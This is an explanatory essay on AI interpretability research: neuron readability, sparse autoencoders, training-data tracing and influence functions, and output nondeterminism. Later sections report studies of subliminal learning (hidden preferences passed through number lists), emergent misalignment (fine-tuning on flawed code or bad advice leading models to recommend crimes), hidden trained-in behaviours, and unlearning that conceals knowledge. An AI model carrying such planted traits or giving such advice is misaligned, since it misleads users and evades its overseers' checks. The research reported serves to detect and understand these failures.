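When only A is active, the unwanted readings are negative, so max(0, …) removes them and the answer is exactly right. When A and B are both active, they interfere and both readings drop to 0.5. A neuron that receives only the reading for A gets the same input whether A is fully active alongside another feature or half active by itself. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and every reading is zero.

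Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active at the same time. If each is active in one case in 100, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about one case in 3,400. If each is instead active half the time, this happens in half of all cases.

The example also shows how superposition would produce polysemantic neurons. If the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, the first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so it responds to all three. Someone who examined the neurons one at a time would find no neuron that responds only to A, although anyone who knew the three arrows could easily read A.

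Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the original list. In one experiment, five features of differing importance had to fit into two numbers. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones at overlapping angles. Networks without max(0, …) at the end never stored extra features.

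In a similar experiment with 20 features and five numbers, the least important features overlapped first, and the network arranged them in pairs of arrows pointing in opposite directions. As features became rarer, the more important ones began to overlap too.

These results prove that superposition can occur. But Elhage and colleagues deliberately built their networks with too few dimensions to give each feature its own, and they wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

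### Untangling with a second network

If the features are hidden directions, the usual tool for finding them has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Researchers train it to convert one layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero at any given moment, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. In the example above, a successful sparse autoencoder would turn the two mixed numbers into three separate ones, one for each arrow. The autoencoder does not label these numbers, so a person still has to look at what activates each one and work out what it stands for.

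*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders uncovered curve detectors in the network's early layers, filling gaps in the set researchers had found by studying single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that each had a clearer meaning.

The rebuilt activations are only approximate, though, and the errors can make the model much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it about as bad at predicting the next token as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The autoencoder's list leaves out whatever part of the model's computation it fails to rebuild.

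A tidy list can also be misleading. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that research on neural networks has the same problem. Sparse autoencoders, attributions and even some methods that intervene in a network can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence until researchers have compared it with what the same method finds in an untrained network.

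None of this has ended the use of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes new work on them from June 2026.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

The second network would be unnecessary if the neurons were readable after all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons a language model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the plural "managers" is closer. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a publicly downloadable model with about 8 billion weights.

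The researchers scored each neuron by its influence on the choice of verb, then kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. In the reverse test, replacing only those neurons' activations with their averages removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller or more faithful.

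Earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because researchers had mostly studied each layer's output, which mixes the activations of its neurons. Circuits built from the unmixed activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output. A better scoring method closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

The small circuit for verb agreement shows that neurons are sometimes few enough to study one by one. But verb agreement is a narrow task with an obvious right answer, and finding a small circuit for it does not show that each neuron in the circuit has a meaning.

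### InceptionV1, trained again

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's main experiment returned to InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. He blames design problems that made the later layers overflow, along with weak tools that made them look even worse. He retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

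He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, single neurons in the smallest versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular cars. This is the most informative part of his case because the two accounts predict different results as size changes, but he tested only one family of image networks.

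Cammarata also reinterprets the famous examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Another example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata finds that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

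The missing curve detectors are harder to explain this way, because they were missing from early layers, and overflow in the late layers can't have caused that.

### What counts as one job

The result that drew the most attention came from a language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activations, which can mean different things, so Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. In preliminary audits, about 90% of the poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

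Earlier figures were far lower. As Cammarata recalls, in 2023 a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. A project he started at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for success have all changed since then, so the jump to 90% does not measure progress on a single scale.

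The audit's results depend heavily on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. An auditor who considers only strong activations will record one job for this neuron, while an auditor who includes the weak ones may record several. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on this choice, and on whether related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. When he examined small samples more closely, considering strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

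He thinks it is more useful to ask why several things share a neuron. He attributes this to a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training by building on what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step follows from the one before.

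The idea is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, as they did with the salmon's brain and human emotions. Watching a neuron during training, as Cammarata has done, is a better test than inventing a connection afterwards, because it shows whether the intermediate step appears.

### Switching off the weak neurons

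Strong activations deserve more attention if weak ones contribute little to the output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weak ones contribute in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, in which a router selects a few blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, rose by 2.9%.

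The neurons they switched off differed from token to token. Someone explaining a single step can therefore ignore most neurons with only a small drop in accuracy, but the result does not show that the model could do without 92% of them altogether. How small the drop is remains debatable, since Bushnaq had pointed out that, for sparse autoencoders, a modest-looking rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training.

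The result may not hold for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning that all their neurons take part in every step.

| Family of dense models | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
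|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rises steeply. Reading the 286,000 short descriptions needed to cover a single token would take a person about 50 days, at one description every five seconds for eight hours a day.

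The 92.2% figure also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's one shared expert, which is always on. Tigges and colleagues did not switch off any of its neurons. inneratom-ai calculates that, with those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share it needs to 12%.

Some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router. These neurons look unusually selective only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

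### Testing written descriptions

A label for a neuron is more convincing if it predicts something. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one in ordinary language. They then gave the descriptions to a separate judge model and tested what the judge could do with them.

In one test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. That comparison is fairly easy. A neuron for Colorado almost never fires on random passages, so even a vague description such as "places in the American West" might score well.

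In a harder test, the judge had to simulate a neuron's activation token by token in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, then substituted the simulated activations. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. The judge also used the descriptions to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because it goes beyond the texts on which the neurons were already known to fire.

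The researchers also define a neuron's function by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, whereas earlier researchers checked whether the texts that activate it look alike. They group the results into what they call modes. Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the others. Their Colorado neuron, for example, has a rare second mode for "Tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

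All such tests depend on the texts that researchers choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on malicious prompts designed to get around its safeguards, because people want to interpret models partly to foresee harmful behaviour in new situations. The post also proposes that an explanation should tell a reader more about what the model will do than the prompt does. The label "Colorado" on a neuron that fires when the prompt mentions Colorado would not meet this standard.

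### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons concern what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute. The work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

For each token, each neuron in a language model multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream, which every later layer reads from. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to translate a neuron's contribution into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe this tool as reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It works by estimating how a small change in one layer affects the final output, averaged over many positions in many texts.

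One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes "John" in the model's output. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron therefore looks polysemantic (responsive to unrelated subjects) if judged only by its inputs, even though its effect on the output is clear.

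In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This is evidence against the simplest version of superposition among neurons. If one neuron stood for both cats and cars and its fixed list contained both, it would add both every time it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. The result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one subject, since the John neuron responds to at least two.

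Facts are more spread out, so a single neuron rarely holds a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person can still make sense of them.

### Where overlap may remain

Even if neurons are mostly clean, superposition may exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. Space is also scarcer in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 possible tokens but only 4,096 numbers in its residual stream for each token, so the possible tokens alone cannot each have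 their own number. One method for splitting a network's weights into components also yielded fewer working components in the neuron layers than there were neurons.

Her view would explain how Elhage and colleagues could be right about the mechanism while Cammarata is right about most neurons. Even if she is right, a person could know what a neuron does and still be unable to read its input directly, because every neuron takes its input from the residual stream.

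Some older experiments gave conflicting results about individual neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched seven language models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, for more than 100 features. In the middle layers it found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature, but in the early layers many features were spread over overlapping combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network older than InceptionV1, certain combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. Cammarata's point about flawed early designs might explain the AlexNet result. It fits the language models less well, and in those models whether single neurons can be read may depend on the layer.

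### From readable parts to a whole computation

Anyone could label the neurons in the two-neuron network, but explaining the output also required knowing how the last step combined the neurons. In a large model, thousands of neurons contribute to each token, and each neuron's effect depends on many others.

Researchers can sometimes trace how a network's parts combine to produce an answer. Arora and colleagues studied prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of its state, so the model has to work out the state first. They found small groups of neurons that handled particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the answer by changing those neurons. This explains how the parts work together, but only for one kind of question. Complexity proofs also give no reason to expect that a quick search will always find such a circuit.

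Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly dispute its move from understanding parts of a network to understanding the whole. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He also complained that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

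Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because the first is about how much of a model's workings people understand, while the second is about how many neurons have a recognisable main function. A reader could have a good label for nearly every neuron and still not know why a model wrote a particular sentence. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

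Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the matter. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. But Arora and colleagues and the Anthropic fellows reached compatible results on a different model, so the case for readable neurons does not depend on Goodfire alone.

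People can use readable neurons without understanding the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons related to harmful content to detect harmful text. This worked better than searching for keywords, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models, and helped show how most methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge hide it rather than remove it.

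### When the interpreter is another model

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. At ten minutes each, a specialist working full-time would need more than a century to describe them all, so AI agents now write many of the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues had agents run the experiments on neurons and write up the findings. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent for some of their neuron selections.

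Agents also do work that used to require a researcher. Elie, who is not an expert in the field, had questions about an Anthropic paper on how language models represent concepts. Elie discussed them with the AI model Fable, let it run the experiments almost by itself, and had it write most of the resulting article, *J-space, open models*. Elie also reads most papers through an agent, and published a separate version of the results for other people's agents to read. Such results may pass from one AI model to another before a person sees them.

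This arrangement uses one opaque model to explain another. It isn't necessarily circular, because a person can test a description without knowing how the agent arrived at it. If the description mentions Colorado, they can write a sentence about Denver and check whether the neuron fires. But a person can't repeat this for a million neurons, so the large-scale tests use a model as the judge. The 95% and 73% figures therefore measure how useful the descriptions are to a language model. People might do better or worse with the same descriptions.

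Agents also make mistakes that people may not notice. Cammarata describes a tool that attributed unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, which was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool considered only the words before that point. Cammarata found the error by looking at the cases himself. Somebody also found that the John neuron's description was incomplete by examining what the neuron added.

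Agents let a model specialist search and check parts of a table of weights. They help a lay reader less. A rejected loan applicant would understand the label "missed payments" on a neuron, but would have to rely on a specialist or an agent to determine whether that neuron had affected the decision.

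## Studies that trace outputs back to training data

Labels on a network's neurons describe what training produced, but not which examples produced it. Those examples are easy to find for a scorecard but very hard to find for a language model.

### A table and a corpus

Suppose the lender fitted its scorecard to 10,000 past loans. Each loan is a row in a table that records whether the borrower had missed a payment, had a new account and later defaulted. An analyst who spends three seconds on each row can read the whole table in a working day. Both inputs are yes-or-no, so the weights depend on only eight numbers, the counts of borrowers and defaults for each of the four kinds of applicant. The analyst can see how one borrower affected the model by deleting that row and refitting, which is almost instant.

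*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published all the training data. The main training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, about three-quarters of it from web pages. One person reading five tokens a second would take about 38,000 years to read it.

Deleting one document and retraining the model is just as impractical. Training the larger Olmo 3 model, before the final stages that turn it into an assistant, took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised chips. Repeating this for each document would take about 500 million years on the same chips.

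### What audits find

Computers can search a corpus that is too large for anyone to read. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built tools that count and search through more than 35 terabytes of text. They found that about half the documents in two large corpora, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. They also found personal information, toxic language and questions from the tests that researchers use to compare models. A model trained on a test question may simply reproduce the answer, so its score can overstate its ability.

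Developers now run similar checks before training. After discarding spam and other poor text, the Olmo 3 team had 38.7 billion web documents, and 67% of them were exact copies of others. Removing these and the near-copies left 9.7 billion. The team then deliberately included up to seven copies of the web pages that a classifier rated highest. It also used a language model to check its academic PDFs for sensitive personal data, and removed 4.9% of them at that step. So other models helped choose Olmo 3's training data, and no person could review all their decisions.

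An audit of training data can reveal only what somebody thought to search for, so a paraphrase of a test question may remain after the question itself is removed. An audit also describes the data rather than the model. Finding a phone number in the data does not show that the model can repeat it.

### Matching an output to training text

With *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a user can instead start from a particular answer. The tool highlights the parts of the answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. It works for earlier models in the Olmo family, one of which was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens.

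Reading through the corpus for every answer would take far too long, so the team built an index in advance that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The software can then search for a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain the phrase. About 42 halvings narrow 4.6 trillion positions down to one. OLMoTrace keeps the matches that are long and contain unusual words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by the keywords they share with the conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

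In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The user could open a web page from the training data that contained the same words and judge whether the site was reliable. In another, the model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and one line of its calculation appeared in the training data.

Lay readers can use this tool without knowing anything about weights or gradients, but they can easily misread the results. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is neither a cause of the output nor evidence that the output is true. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, because it could have learned the fact from many others.

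OLMoTrace can also miss a source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens but poorly on passages of more than 15, because each new name broke the match.

### Estimating what moved an output

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how an output would change if a particular example had been left out of the training data. Koh and Liang, who flipped a network's predictions by altering a training photograph, adapted the method from statistics in 2017.

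A model with one weight is enough to show how it works. Suppose a lender has ten past borrowers, four of whom defaulted, and gives every applicant the same chance of default, *w*. If the error for each borrower is half the squared difference between *w* and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), training sets *w* to the average, 0.4. Deleting one defaulter and refitting gives 3/9, or about 0.33. The influence function estimates this change with a formula:

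change in output ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(output) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(example)

Here *n* is the number of examples, 10. The gradient for the deleted example, *g*(example), is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so this borrower was pulling the weight upwards. *H* is the curvature of the average error, or how sharply the error rises as the weight moves away from its best value, and is 1 in this model. The gradient of the output, *g*(output), is also 1, because the output is the weight itself. The estimated change is therefore −0.06, which gives an output of 0.34 rather than the true 0.33. With 1,000 borrowers in the same proportions, the estimate would be off by less than a millionth.

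In a neural network, each gradient is a list with one number per weight, and *H* is a table with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, the table has a billion billion entries, so researchers must approximate it. GradSim, the crudest method, ignores curvature and checks whether the gradients for the example and the output point in similar directions. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients. K-FAC, in theory usually the most accurate of the three, splits the table into smaller pieces, layer by layer.

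The formula also assumes that training has reached a low point of the error, where any change to the weights would increase the error. Neural networks rarely reach such a point. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Even a perfect estimate for one document could mislead. If two documents state the same fact, removing only one may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from both.

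### Checking the estimates by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training examples a model learned from. They chose a grammatical pattern, removed every sentence in which their software detected it, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left. They then selected test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first had presumably learned these from the removed sentences. They checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked as most influential came from the removed set.

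Up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. Many of the sentences without the pattern were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, when sentences that named only one half were not counted. The team also removed the supporting sentences for about 660 facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia, and the retrained model lost only 261 of those facts. The filter may have missed some sentences, but earlier research suggests that models also guess facts from related ones, in which case no document is the source of the answer.

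These models were small. The largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's, and the team scored only a sample of the sentences. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computing. The retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar in small models, took about 5,700 hours on specialised chips.

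### Number lists that pass on a preference

Even when a dataset is small enough for one person to read, that person may have no idea what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known case, which they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After discarding anything that was not a properly formatted list, they kept 10,000 continuations. They fine-tuned a "student" on them, which means that they gave a finished model some further training on a small dataset. The student started as a copy of the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction. A control student learned from lists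 by a teacher with no favourite animal. For several animals, the first student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite as its own.

The lists contained at most 100,000 numbers, which a person could read in about 28 hours at one number a second, but reading them would not help. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists. Given one of each, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

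The effect can be very large, but it is inconsistent. In Qwen2.5-7B, lists from a teacher that favored Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06% to 78%. Lists from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals, and a third model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When the researchers adjusted all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but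 in only 13% when there was none.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it tested, but it too used LoRA, so it does not answer this objection. It does offer a method for detecting and blocking the transfer, so a specialist may be able to find it even when a reader cannot.

The transfer also seems to depend on how closely the two models are related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Olmo and Qwen models in either direction when the data were numbers. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study in which ordinary text did carry a trait between different kinds of model. Its own experiments passed seven traits down through successive models, and the traits mostly faded or held steady.

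If the same lists change one model but not another, their effect depends on the model as well as the lists. Nobody could discover that effect by inspecting the data without also knowing about the model and how the training worked.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In other cases, a reader can see what is wrong with the data but would struggle to predict the result. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers, such as recommending crimes, to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

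In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained a model on flawed code and found that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions they had fixed beforehand. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggested that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the code rather than to the flaws.

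*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad advice about other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice, so the examples a human reviewer is most likely to miss may be at least as harmful as the obvious ones.

The evidence about intention is less settled. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion weights and found no such difference. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8% after training on the educational version.

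Comparing such percentages across studies is risky. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the percentages depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They tested eight models on 13 training datasets with the same method, measuring eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

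Influence functions can help show which training examples matter. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, even though those examples were also bad advice. Influence scores predicted the effect of removing examples better than a classifier that rated how harmful each example looked did.

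Knowing which examples matter does not explain why bad career advice would change a model's answers about anything else. One theory is that fine-tuning strengthens a general "reckless character" that the model already represents. Nadaf found a pattern of activations matching this description and blocked it throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, although the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the pattern contributes to misaligned answers in that one model, and it came from studying the model's activations rather than its training examples.

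### What disclosure would add

Outsiders cannot attempt these studies on most commercial models because of secrecy, which Burrell distinguished from the opacity that comes with scale. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI models through a fine-tuning service that no longer exists, so others can repeat the work only on different models. Nief and colleagues add that OpenAI gave no details of how the service trained its models.

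*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, including new ones about how they acquire data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, because the team made several indicators stricter and added four companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies submitted reports on their models, and the index team wrote the reports for the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

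The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". A newspaper or a regulator can learn from a summary what kinds of sources a developer used, but a tool like OLMoTrace requires the full training text, and estimating the influence of training data requires both the text and the model's weights.

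Full disclosure of training data would let a novelist search for her own book and let researchers check for test questions. It would also have drawbacks. Liu and colleagues warn that tracing tools make personal data and copyrighted text in a corpus easier to find.

Access to the training data would not make its effects easy to work out. Paulo and colleagues had their model's weights and all 5,900 examples, few enough to read in a week or two. They still trained 12 models for each way of filtering the examples, because a single run could have misled them. The influence scores also worked best on the model they were computed from. Other models became misaligned when trained on the same advice, but the examples that mattered most were different.

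## Measurements of probabilistic outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its weights have not changed. This variation has several sources, some of them easy to understand, although people often cite it as a reason why such models are opaque. One source is the random draw of each token from the model's probabilities. Those probabilities can also differ slightly between runs of the same system. Finally, the answer may be uncertain because it concerns the future or because the training data did not contain the relevant fact.

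### From scores to a token

Suppose a model has only three tokens to choose from and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*(token) = e^(score/*T*) / (the sum of e^(score/*T*) over all tokens)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the higher scores dominate. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%.

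| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token, so the output should in theory always be the same.

This step is transparent because anyone with the scores can check the probabilities with a calculator, and anyone who records the random number used for the draw can repeat the draw. Explaining why the scores were 2, 1 and 0 is hard because they depend on all the earlier layers.

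Developers use random sampling on purpose. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), always choosing the most likely token often makes text repetitive, while sampling tends to make it more fluent and can improve answers to reasoning problems. Users cannot always control how random the sampling is. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let them choose a temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

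Small chances of disagreement add up over a long answer. If two runs have a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, they have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of agreeing on all of 100 tokens, and about a 0.7% chance of agreeing on all of 500. Once two answers differ by a single token, they tend to diverge further.

However, outputs with different wording can still give the same result. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, and for 33 of the requirements it produced the same number of valid test cases in every run.

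### Variation with sampling switched off

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

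The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it instead adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds this to 1,240.

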